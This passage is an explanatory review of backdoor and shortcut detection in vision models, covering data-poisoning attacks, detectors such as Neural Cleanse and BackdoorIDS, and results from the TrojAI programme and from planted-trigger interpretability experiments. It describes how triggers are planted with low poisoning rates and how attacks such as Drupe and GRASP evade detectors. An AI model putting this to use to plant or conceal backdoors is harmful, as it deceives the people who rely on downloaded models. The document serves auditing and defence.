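# Finding Backdoors and Shortcut Features in Vision Models with Learned Feature Dictionaries

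## Backdoors, shortcuts and what an auditor can inspect

A backdoor, which security researchers also call a trojan, is a rule that an attacker plants in an image classifier. The classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives a label the attacker chose, called the target class. A shortcut is a rule that a classifier learned by accident, because something irrelevant in its training pictures happened to appear with the right answer. Either can go unnoticed in a model that scores well on standard tests.

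The risk grows because many users download a model or pay someone else to train one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presents an attack on such users. Its street-sign classifier worked normally except that it identified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs.

An auditor, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model that others trained, can look for backdoors and shortcuts by searching for inputs that trigger them. A newer approach is to break the network's internal activations down into a learned dictionary of features and check whether one of those features represents a backdoor or shortcut.

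### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset and applies a simple non-linear function. Gu and colleagues write this step as aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ is the activation of layer i and a₀ is the image. The last layer produces one score per class, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights to make these labels match those in the training set as closely as possible, but it doesn't specify which features of the image the network should use.

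In a convolutional network, each number in a layer depends only on a small region of the layer below. The network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Filters in early layers often detect edges. Much of the research on backdoors uses convolutional networks, such as the 18-layer ResNet-18.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It adds another token, CLS, which collects information from the whole image and whose final state determines the label. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens and a small network processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and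 colleagues, 2026) treats each activation in this stream as a sum of many directions, each representing a feature the model has learned. There can be more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If this is right, a trigger might have its own direction.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on pictures and captions from the web so that a picture and its caption end up close together in a shared space. It has no fixed list of classes, so the user classifies a photograph by writing candidate labels ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), encoding each one, and choosing the label whose vector is nearest to the image's vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example pictures of the classes.

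### Poisoning a training set

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. Suppose an attacker takes 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (1 percent), none of them showing frogs, stamps the same 3-by-3-pixel patch on each, and changes their labels to "frog". Only the patch reliably predicts the label in the tampered images, so a model trained on this set in the normal way reduces its training error by learning to associate the patch with "frog".

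Two measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that an image with the trigger gets the target label, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write as Pr[f(T(x)) = y_target], with T the operation that applies the trigger. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them frogs. The attacker stamps the patch on the other 9,000; if 8,900 come out as frogs, the ASR is 98.9 percent. (It makes sense to leave the real frogs out. A perfectly innocent classifier would call them frogs anyway and so start with an ASR of about 10 percent.)

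An attacker can succeed with far fewer than 500 images. In the experiments of *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), adding a 3-by-3 patch to 50 images, or 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, gave an average ASR of 99.92 percent across ten ResNet-18 models. Their clean accuracy averaged 91.59 percent, against 91.61 percent for ten models without a backdoor. The difference is two test images in 10,000, so a buyer who checks only accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

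Karayalçin and colleagues worked with ready-made backdoored vision transformers and found that, at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, some of the models had an attack success rate (ASR) of only about 40 to 70 percent. The poisoning rate an attacker needs depends on the architecture, the dataset and the trigger.

The backdoor in the frog example is "all-to-one", meaning that the patch makes the model classify images from every class as frogs. An attacker may instead want the patch to work on only one source class, which is harder to achieve. In the 2025 experiments, poisoning images from a single source class gave an ASR of 92.16 percent on that class, but the patch also flipped 54.27 percent of images from classes the attacker did not mean to affect. Adding some patched images with their correct labels reduced this spillover to 24.55 percent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall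 and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes using the same method to build test models whose triggers work only on the intended class.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning data, either by altering the training process directly or by editing the weights of a finished model, so there may be no poisoned dataset to find.

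### What a trigger can look like

The simplest trigger is a patch, a small, fixed, often visible pattern in one place. In a blended trigger, the attacker mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture, an approach that goes back to *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). One common version uses a Hello Kitty drawing. The term is also used more loosely. The "blend" attack in the 2025 experiments is a faint patch, 3 by 3 and mixed in at 20 percent strength, so a detector that catches it may not catch a trigger spread across the whole image.

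*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) describes a backdoor trigger that warps the image rather than adding a pattern to it. The attacker lays a coarse grid over the image (4 by 4 points in the paper's experiments), shifts each point by a small random amount, and interpolates smoothly between the points to get a displacement for every pixel. The attacker then uses this same warp for every triggered image. Networks trained in the ordinary way on such images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which made the backdoor easy to detect. The training therefore also included correctly labelled images with randomly disturbed warps, which forced the network to respond to the one chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 94.15 percent and an ASR of 99.55 percent. People asked to tell real images from altered ones were wrong 28 percent of the time, compared with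 less than 8 percent for four older kinds of trigger. The method requires the attacker to control the training as well as the data.

Sample-specific triggers change from image to image, so a defender has no single pattern to reconstruct. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) contrasts them with most earlier attacks, which used one fixed trigger. The category overlaps with warping attacks. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, also classifies the warping attack WaNet as sample-specific, presumably because one fixed warp changes different pixels in different images.

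Clean-label attacks differ in how the poisoned images are labelled, and the trigger may be ordinary. In the frog example, a person looking through the training set could spot a patched truck labelled "frog". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) avoids this by poisoning only images whose labels look right. The attacker slightly alters real pictures of the target class to make them hard for the network to classify, then adds the trigger. Because the usual features are now less useful for classifying these pictures, training encourages the network to rely on the trigger instead.

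A trigger can also be a real object in front of the camera. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers. Abbasi and colleagues describe triggers such as sunglasses and stickers as highly effective under many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. The attacker may not need to take new photographs. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger (2022) searched existing collections such as ImageNet for objects that appear alongside things from other classes, and found that relabelling those pictures was enough to plant a working backdoor.

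### Shortcuts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations in data from shortcuts in models. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. A model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of one class.

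The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95 percent of the birds in the training set have the matching background. A classifier that looked only at the background would score about 95 percent on that set, but close to zero on waterbirds standing on land. So researchers split the test images by label and background and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for the group where the model does worst.

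CelebA serves the same purpose with faces. It holds 202,599 images of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Shortcut researchers usually train a model to predict hair colour. Few of the blond people in the set are men, so the model can rely on gender and do badly on blond men. Backdoor researchers use CelebA too. Nguyen and Tran combined three other attributes into eight classes, and their warping trigger reached an ASR of 99.33 percent.

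Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Water in the background is a shortcut if the model is meant to classify birds, but it would be a relevant feature if the task were to classify habitats. So an auditor who finds that a model responds strongly to water still has to decide whether the model should rely on it for its task.

CLIP uses written text as a shortcut for identifying objects. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI demonstrated this with a typographic attack: they stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. Nobody planted this weakness. Reading was probably useful during training because web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, and it causes errors only when the word and the object disagree. But anyone with a pen can exploit it much as an attacker would use a backdoor trigger.

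### What the two have in common

Backdoors and shortcuts both tie a feature to a label that the feature does not determine. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a backdoor trigger as a spurious feature that an adversary has correlated with the label by distorting the sampling. On this view, a tool that finds one might also find the other.

For an auditor, however, the differences matter. Unlike a shortcut such as the water behind waterbirds, a backdoor is chosen by someone with every reason to hide it. Its trigger may be in only one training image in a thousand, whereas a shortcut feature usually appears in a large part of the data. Most importantly, ordinary test images contain the shortcut, so an auditor can reveal the model's errors by finding less common images, such as waterbirds on land. Clean test images don't contain a patch trigger, so the activations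 recorded on them may never include the trigger's feature. This is a serious obstacle for any method that learns its features from clean data.

Backdoors and shortcuts are not always clearly distinct. Sunglasses used as a trigger also appear in ordinary photographs, and Reese and colleagues report accidental weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, that an attacker could exploit like planted backdoors.

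### What the auditor has to work with

Methods for finding these faults differ in what they need. Five assets come up again and again.

- The training data. An auditor who has it can look for mislabelled or unusual images. TrojAI concentrated on methods that do without it, because organisations often get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see what went into them.
- Clean images, which the auditor trusts to be free of the trigger. Many defences need some. The fine-tuning defences in Wu and colleagues' benchmark used 5 percent of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 means 2,500 images. The detectors in the 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10 needed anything from none to 250 per class.
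- The weights. With them an auditor can read activations, switch components off and compute how the output responds to small changes. Without them there is only the option of sending in images and looking at the answers. Feature dictionaries need access to activations, so they are out of reach for an auditor with queries alone.
- A clean reference model, ideally the one from which someone fine-tuned the suspect model. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights did best on smaller models when reference models were available. Planting a backdoor in a pretrained model also moved its weights only slightly, which in some ways made detection easier.
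- Known triggers. An investigator who has the trigger can make pairs of images, with and without it, and compare the activations directly. For shortcuts the counterpart is knowing which images have which background.

Figures for detection or removal hold only for someone with the same model access, data and knowledge of the trigger as the experimenters. Karayalçin and colleagues assume full knowledge of the trigger to study how a network represents it, and they say the method is not meant as a defence because a real defender would not have that knowledge. Someone auditing a downloaded model will often have the weights and perhaps a few hundred clean images, but not know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like.

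## How backdoor detectors work without feature dictionaries

Some backdoor detectors examine the training data and pick out images to delete. Others test each input to a trained model and decide whether to reject it. An auditor with only a downloaded classifier and a few hundred clean images needs a detector that judges whether the model itself contains a backdoor.

Few published defences detect whether a model has a backdoor. Wu and colleagues classify the 32 defences in their benchmark by input and output, and only two, including Neural Cleanse, count as doing this. About half pick out poisoned images, and nearly all the rest try to remove a backdoor from a model that the defender already distrusts. The benchmark tests the defences at five poisoning rates, on four architectures and four datasets, for 11,492 pairings of attack and defence. Wu and colleagues built it because researchers had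 usually tested a new method against a handful of older ones, on a handful of models. They also describe an arms race in which new attacks soon break the assumptions a defence makes about backdoors, so it matters what each detector assumes.

### Filtering the training data

Activation clustering, a method from 2018, needs a model already trained on the suspect data. In the frog example, 5,500 training images carry the label "frog": 5,000 real frogs and 500 images of other things with a patch. The defender runs all of them through the model, records the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces these to a few dimensions and clusters them into two groups. Because the network identifies real frogs by their appearance and the other images by the patch, the two kinds of image should fall into different groups. A group with only 9 percent of the class looks suspicious, since a clean class tends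 to split more evenly. The defender deletes the small group and retrains the model.

Spectral signatures, also from 2018, replace the clustering with a single direction. For each label, the defender averages the activations to get μ, finds the unit vector v along which the activations vary most, and gives image i the score

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²,

where hᵢ is that image's activation. If the poisoned images differ from the rest in some consistent way, they stretch the cloud of points along that difference, v lines up with it, and the poisoned images get the highest scores. The defender removes the top scorers.

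Both methods need enough poisoned images, different enough from the others, to shape the statistics of their class. Fifty patched images sufficed for a near-perfect attack on CIFAR-10, and they would make up only 1 percent of the frogs. A two-way split might then divide the real frogs by background instead. An attacker who controls the training can also push the two groups together on purpose. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, describe an attack of this kind on image encoders, called Drupe, which narrows the gap between the embeddings of triggered and clean images. (An embedding is the vector an encoder puts out for a whole image.)

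CLIP poses another problem for these filters because its training images have captions instead of class labels to sort by. A test for poisoned CLIP samples proposed in 2025 needs no labels. It measures how close an image's nearest neighbours are in the embedding space, since poisoned samples tend to be farther from their neighbours than clean ones.

### Testing pictures as they arrive

STRIP, from 2019, tests one incoming picture at a time. The defender blends the picture with many different clean images, runs each blend through the model and computes the average entropy of the predictions, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ and pⱼ is the probability of class j. For an ordinary picture, the predictions are uncertain and change with the image blended in, so the average entropy is high. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the target class whatever the defender mixes in,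 and the entropy stays near zero. The defender flags pictures whose average entropy falls below a threshold set using clean images.

Detection by blending assumes that the trigger survives blending and works regardless of the rest of the picture. A patch usually meets both conditions. A trigger that works on only one source class may not, because the blended-in images come from other classes. A faint warp across the whole picture may not survive blending.

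STRIP uses class predictions, which an encoder doesn't produce by itself. Huang and colleagues describe PatchProcessing as its counterpart for encoders. It drops or shuffles patches of the picture and checks whether the label changes. Their own detector, BackdoorIDS, needs neither labels nor clean images. It relies on the observation that nearly all of the attention in a triggered picture goes to the trigger, where attention means which parts of the picture influence the output. Hiding other parts of the picture therefore changes the embedding very little, but once enough of the trigger is hidden that it stops working, the embedding changes abruptly.

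BackdoorIDS looks for the jump by dividing the picture into 256 patches and blacking them out one after another in random order. It keeps the first three-quarters of the resulting sequence, and the encoder turns each version into an embedding. The detector then multiplies the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings by a constant (5 for small networks trained from scratch, 50 for CLIP) and uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points. It classifies the picture as clean if DBSCAN finds one group and as triggered if it finds more. A trigger that fits inside one patch has only about a 2 percent chance of being hidden among the first five patches, so the early embeddings lie very close together, the radius is tiny, and the later jump splits the sequence.

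Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS on four attacks, one of them on two versions of CLIP. It caught 83 to 97 percent of triggered pictures, compared with 41 to 84 percent for PatchProcessing and 7 to 89 percent for DeDe, a detector that learns to reconstruct images from their embeddings. BackdoorIDS's lowest rate, against Drupe, understates its performance, because only about half of the triggered pictures it missed set off the backdoor.

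False alarms are a bigger problem. At the default settings, BackdoorIDS flagged 17 to 28 percent of clean pictures. In the test on CLIP with a vision transformer, where 5 percent of the pictures had the trigger, the detector caught 48 of the 50 triggered pictures in every 1,000 but also stopped about 245 clean ones, so roughly five in six alarms were false. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 46.9 percent when each stopped clean picture was counted as an error, while the ASR fell from 99.99 to 4.12 percent. Huang and colleagues report that basing the radius on more than five embeddings can bring false alarms close to zero with a slightly lower detection rate, so the defaults may not be the best choice. Heavy JPEG compression (below a quality setting of 40) defeated the detector completely on the same CLIP model.

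Even with a perfect run-time test, an auditor could not detect a backdoor in a model until someone submitted an image containing the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, started this line of work. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains the intuition geometrically. If a patch makes the model label every image "frog", then the region of input space with that label must extend close to the images of every other class. An unusually small change should therefore be enough to make the model label an arbitrary image "frog".

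The defender measures that change for each class in turn. For a candidate class t, the search adjusts a pattern Δ, which holds the colours of the supposed trigger, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022), which reuses the search, treats the mask as ones and zeros. In practice the optimiser usually works with values in between. A clean image x becomes

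x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ CE(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁,

summed over the clean images. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model f confidently gives the label t, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, in effect the size of the trigger. The weight λ sets how much the search cares about size. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) gives the settings of one recent implementation: 300 steps per class, a weight of 0.02 on mask size, a further small penalty on ragged masks, and an early stop once the model's average confidence in t reaches 99 percent.

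The search always returns something, since a large enough patch of frog will make any image look like a frog to the model. The evidence lies in comparing the mask sizes across classes. Suppose the ten classes of CIFAR-10 give sizes 20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 106 and 110. The median is 99.5. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 7.5, 10.5 and 79.5, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.0. Multiplying by 1.4826 puts this on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The first class therefore scores

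79.5 / (1.4826 × 4.0) ≈ 13.4.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual cut-off as 2. No other class reaches it. The closest, with a mask of size 110, scores about 1.8, and its mask is unusually large, whereas a backdoor would make it unusually small. An ordinary standard deviation would have worked less well here because the one tiny mask inflates it to about 24.6, so the suspicious class would score only 2.9.

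Trigger inversion outputs a target class and a picture of the supposed trigger, which an auditor can inspect and test. This makes it more informative than most detectors, provided its assumptions hold.

The search assumes that the trigger works on images from any class. If it works only on trucks, the search has to consider pairs of source and target classes, and ten classes give 90 pairs. Even when the trigger works on every class, the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. The outlier test also assumes that few classes are targets, since small masks for half the classes would lower the median. Finally, the method assumes that the trigger is small, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that it reportedly works less well as triggers grow.

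*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse finds highly successful "triggers" even for classes without a backdoor, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One reconstructed CIFAR-10 trigger resembled an aeroplane, and the model classified it as "airplane". Neural Cleanse's search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a simple patch of the kind it was designed to find.

Most later methods keep the search but change its objective. TABOR adds penalties that steer the search away from implausible triggers, such as masks scattered across the picture. *BEAGLE* (2023) points out that such methods differ mainly in their loss functions, each suited to particular attacks, so a method that works on one attack may fail on another. An auditor therefore can't tell which method to use without knowing the attack.

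FeatureRE tries to overcome this by moving part of the search from pixels to the network's activations. No fixed mask and pattern can reproduce a warp like WaNet's, but the warp may have a consistent effect inside the network. FeatureRE assumes that triggered images share certain activation values whatever else they show, so they all lie on one hyperplane (a flat surface) in activation space. It then looks for a change to the input that moves clean images onto such a hyperplane. Reese and colleagues report that it detected backdoors with 93 percent accuracy in tests that included both patches and WaNet. Of the older detectors, FeatureRE comes closest to searching for a trigger's direction.

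Later methods that build on Neural Cleanse are also faster. Neural Cleanse gives every class the full number of steps, while K-Arm chooses a class to work on at each step, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly but sometimes picking others. Reese and colleagues credit K-Arm with cutting scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner, ABS. Speed determines whether scanning is practical for models that locate several objects in a picture. In a TrojAI round with a 10-minute limit, existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average for one such model, while a specialised method called ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

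Attackers have also adapted to inversion. The GRASP attack changes how quickly the model's output varies around triggered inputs. Gradient-based searches rely on that variation, so GRASP evades inversion without weakening the backdoor. Neural Cleanse is now used mainly as a baseline. *Poison-then-Hide* still ran it in November 2026, but a clean result now rules out little beyond a small, fixed patch that works on every class.

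### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model on any images. In the version that most TrojAI teams used, the defender starts with a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, the defender computes summary numbers such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread and the leading singular values, which measure how much the layer stretches its input along its main directions. A standard classifier then learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones using these numbers. Scanning a new model takes one pass through the classifier, which outputs the probability of a backdoor but doesn't identify the trigger.

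Comparing two networks' weights directly is difficult because neurons have no natural order. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons shuffled, so the weight in row 3, column 7 of one may not correspond to the weight in that position in the other. One method that Reese and colleagues describe sorts each layer's weights before comparing them. On vision transformers trained from random initial weights to read traffic signs, sorting raised the method's AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On the ResNets of TrojAI's September 2022 round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Presumably those models started from the same weights, so their neurons already lined up and sorting only discarded information.

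A simpler test can be run without a collection of example models. The last layer has one row of weights for each class, and in most common architectures its inputs are never negative. If a backdoor makes the model assign any image with the trigger to one class, that class's row tends to accumulate positive weights. The defender sums each row and checks whether one total is an outlier. This works only for triggers that affect images of every class. Setting a reliable threshold still requires example models, because how much the totals vary in clean models depends on the architecture and the data.

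Model size is the main difficulty, even with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Planting a backdoor in a small network means changing some weights a lot, because it has little spare capacity, while a large network can spread the same rule over many tiny changes. Larger models also yield more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid learning chance patterns in the collection. Reese and colleagues caution that their comparison across model sizes also varies the architecture, and a ResNet may show a backdoor more plainly than other designs.

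Detecting some backdoors from a model's weights is provably as hard as solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

### What TrojAI's hidden tests showed

TrojAI gives the best evidence on how these methods perform when their designers can't tune them to the test models. The evaluators trained 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with backdoors, and released some for development. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the US standards institute NIST ran on hidden models, using machines cut off from the network. Each team could submit about twice a day. The evaluators kept a second hidden set of models to check whether teams had used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the first.

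TrojAI's detection work settled on trigger inversion and weight analysis, apart from an inconclusive trial of a feature dictionary. The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in the image rounds. The classification rounds used artificial scenes with a traffic sign in the foreground, and the triggers were coloured polygons or, in some rounds, photo filters like Instagram's.

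| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | classification | 0.91 | not listed |
| August 2020 | classification | 0.91 | not listed |
| December 2020 | classification | 0.92 | not listed |
| February 2021 | classification | 0.93 | not listed |
| August 2022 | object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |

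These are good scores, but results varied widely between teams. In February 2021 one team's inversion method reached 0.93 and another's reached 0.61. Some detectors were also badly overconfident. The programme first ranked them by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better, and answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.69. One entry in August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Teams spent so much time calibrating their probabilities that the organisers eventually switched to AUC.

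An AUC above 0.9 would also mean less outside the competition, where backdoored models surely make up much less than half of all models. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. If one download in a thousand has a backdoor, about 99 percent of the detector's alarms will be false. False alarms were a persistent problem even in TrojAI, partly because clean models have weak spots that behave like triggers.

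Reese and colleagues conclude that inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The image rounds only partly support this. Weight analysis clearly won in September 2022 and clearly lost in February 2023, and model size may not explain the reversal. The object-detection round of August 2022 used two architectures and one dataset, which favoured classifiers trained on example models. The February 2023 round mixed several datasets and architectures, so the models had much less in common for a classifier to learn.

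Inversion should still cope better with large models. A backdoor can be hard to find in a large model's weights when it is spread across them, but the trigger must still change the output, and inversion searches for that change. TrojAI also released fewer example models in later rounds, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored, which gives a weight classifier little to learn from. In a language-model round in April 2024, two teams using methods related to inversion reached an AUC of 1.00, though on only 12 test models. Reese and colleagues still consider large language models an unsolved problem because there are so many possible text triggers.

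In September 2022, detectors did better, counterintuitively, on triggers that were filters recolouring the whole picture than on triggers that were small polygons. Their accuracy on backdoored models dropped by more than 20 percent when no such filter was present. Detectors were also less accurate on models with fewer than 15 classes, at 76 percent compared with 87 percent for the rest.

Some defences seem to carry over to vision transformers better than others. The three teams whose results varied most with architecture all did worse on transformers than on ResNet-50 models. One team's score fell from 95 to 77 percent, but another's fell only from 88 to 83. Two of the three did worse still on MobileNet, a small convolutional network. In the run-time tests of Huang and colleagues, however, PatchProcessing caught 83 percent of triggered pictures on CLIP's vision transformer and 63 percent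 on its ResNet.

Detectors transferred poorly even between similar tasks. The evaluators ran the entries from each of three traffic-sign classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two rounds. One team's December 2020 entries did well on that round's models and badly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team improved with practice, and some of its February 2021 entries also did well on the August 2020 models and acceptably on the December ones. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

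Adapting detectors from images to text took much more work, because an optimiser can change a pixel's colour slightly and see whether the target class becomes more likely, but it can't change a word slightly. PICCOLO, a TrojAI method for text, therefore searches over a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the words with high weights. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on text classifiers. Text detectors also varied in how well they handled weak backdoors, whose triggers work only some of the time. On question-answering models, weak backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. On a later set of large language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 on strong backdoors had widely different scores on weak ones, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

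## Experiments in which people look for planted triggers

TrojAI scored detectors on whether they could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Someone who has to repair a model, or decide where it can safely run, also needs to know what the trigger is. Interpretability tools are meant to show people what a network has learned, so they ought to help identify the trigger.

Testing such tools is awkward because most networks come without an answer sheet. If a tool produces a picture suggesting that a classifier recognises food by looking for forks, nobody can look up whether that is true. Researchers have often settled for judging whether an explanation looks sensible. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, instead planted backdoors with recognisable triggers and measured how often each tool helped people identify them. (Auditing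 games on language models later used the same idea.)

Experimenters know the right answer because they chose the trigger. Ordinary test images don't contain a planted patch, so a tool has to reveal something about inputs the user has never seen, rather than just summarise how the network treats data the user already has. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper agreed that other tests would be useful, such as predicting whether a model can solve maths problems. He preferred planted triggers because the answer is easy to check and experimenters can make the trigger anything they like.

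### Twelve backdoors in one network

Casper and colleagues started with a 50-layer convolutional network (ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They planted 12 backdoors by fine-tuning the network for two passes over a poisoned training set.

Four of the triggers were patches: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, about 8 percent of the area. The experimenters added each patch to 1 in every 3,000 images. They varied its position and colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network would not simply learn to react to a sharp border. The attack success rate ranged from 92 to 98 percent.

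Another four triggers were styles. Style transfer redraws a photograph in the texture of another image, here jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The poisoning rate was again 1 in 3,000, and the attack success rate ranged from 82 to 100 percent.

For the last four, the experimenters relabelled photographs that already contained the trigger, much as Wenger had done. They used an object detector to find forks, apples, sandwiches and doughnuts, and changed the labels of about 1 in every 1,500 training images for each object. Photographs with forks, for instance, were relabelled "cicada". These backdoors were much weaker, with an ASR of 30.8 to 42.8 percent. Casper told Filan that the object detector was imperfect and that the objects came in many shapes and positions. He still considered these triggers the most relevant to practical debugging, because they imitate how a network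 picks up a shortcut from biased data. The argument about unseen inputs is weaker for these triggers, though, since some ordinary test images contain forks.

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image, and the other half worked on only one source class. For example, the green star made the model classify wallets as orangutans. To keep the single-class triggers from affecting other classes, the experimenters paired each poisoned image with an image from another class that had the same trigger but kept its correct label.

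Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, far more than in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but this network contained many backdoors, including four that its creators kept secret for a later competition.

### Saliency maps against an edge detector

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. Some methods calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would change the class score, while others hide or alter parts of the picture and record the effect. Either way, the map can show a trigger only if the trigger is in the picture.

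Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images that already contained patch triggers and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the true outline of the patch. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and ignores the network. They tested the ResNet-50 and VGG-19, an older convolutional network with the same patch backdoors.

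Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one region of the picture at a time and records how much the class score changes, which is close to how BackdoorIDS works. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. Occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together.

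Casper told Filan that saliency maps might still help settle questions of legal responsibility, such as whether a hiring system relied on an applicant's race. They are little help to an auditor looking for an unknown trigger, because anyone who already had a set of misclassified pictures that each contained a smiley face could find the trigger by looking at them.

### Building a picture of the trigger

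In feature synthesis, an optimiser builds an image that pushes the network towards a chosen label, and a person looks at the result for hints of a trigger. This requires no triggered images. The search resembles trigger inversion, but it relies on a person to recognise what the picture shows, unlike the trigger inversion method Neural Cleanse, which compares the sizes of the masks it finds.

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. The first existing method was TABOR, the variant of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties. Four more were versions of feature visualisation, which looks for an image that activates a single neuron as strongly as possible. Two of these used the output neuron for the target class, and two used the ten neurons in the last hidden layer that did most to raise that class's score. In each pair, one version built its images from wave patterns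 (Fourier) and the other used a small image-drawing network (CPPN). The sixth method, the adversarial patch, optimises the pixels of a patch so that it works in many pictures and positions.

An optimiser that can set every pixel freely often produces patterns that fool the network but mean nothing to a person. Robust feature-level adversaries, the seventh existing method, avoid this by using an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. The generator makes a patch, and the procedure pastes it into source images under random transformations and runs them through the classifier. The procedure then adjusts the generator's internal activations, rather than the pixels, to make the target class more likely, and repeats. These adjustments change the patch's shapes and textures, so it tends to look like something recognisable. The first of the new methods fine-tunes the generator's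 weights instead, so it can produce many different patches.

The second new method, SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), looks for real photographs that do the same job as the synthetic patches. Casper and colleagues describe its steps, with settings from experiments on a smaller ResNet-18:

1. Make ten synthetic patches for the target class using robust feature-level adversaries.
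2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Give more weight to the activations that are consistent across the synthetic patches. Activation j gets the weight wⱼ = max(0, 1 − σⱼ/μⱼ), where μⱼ is its mean over the ten patches and σⱼ its standard deviation.
4. Pick the 300 natural images whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of any synthetic patch, leaving out images for which the classifier already ranks the target class in its top ten.
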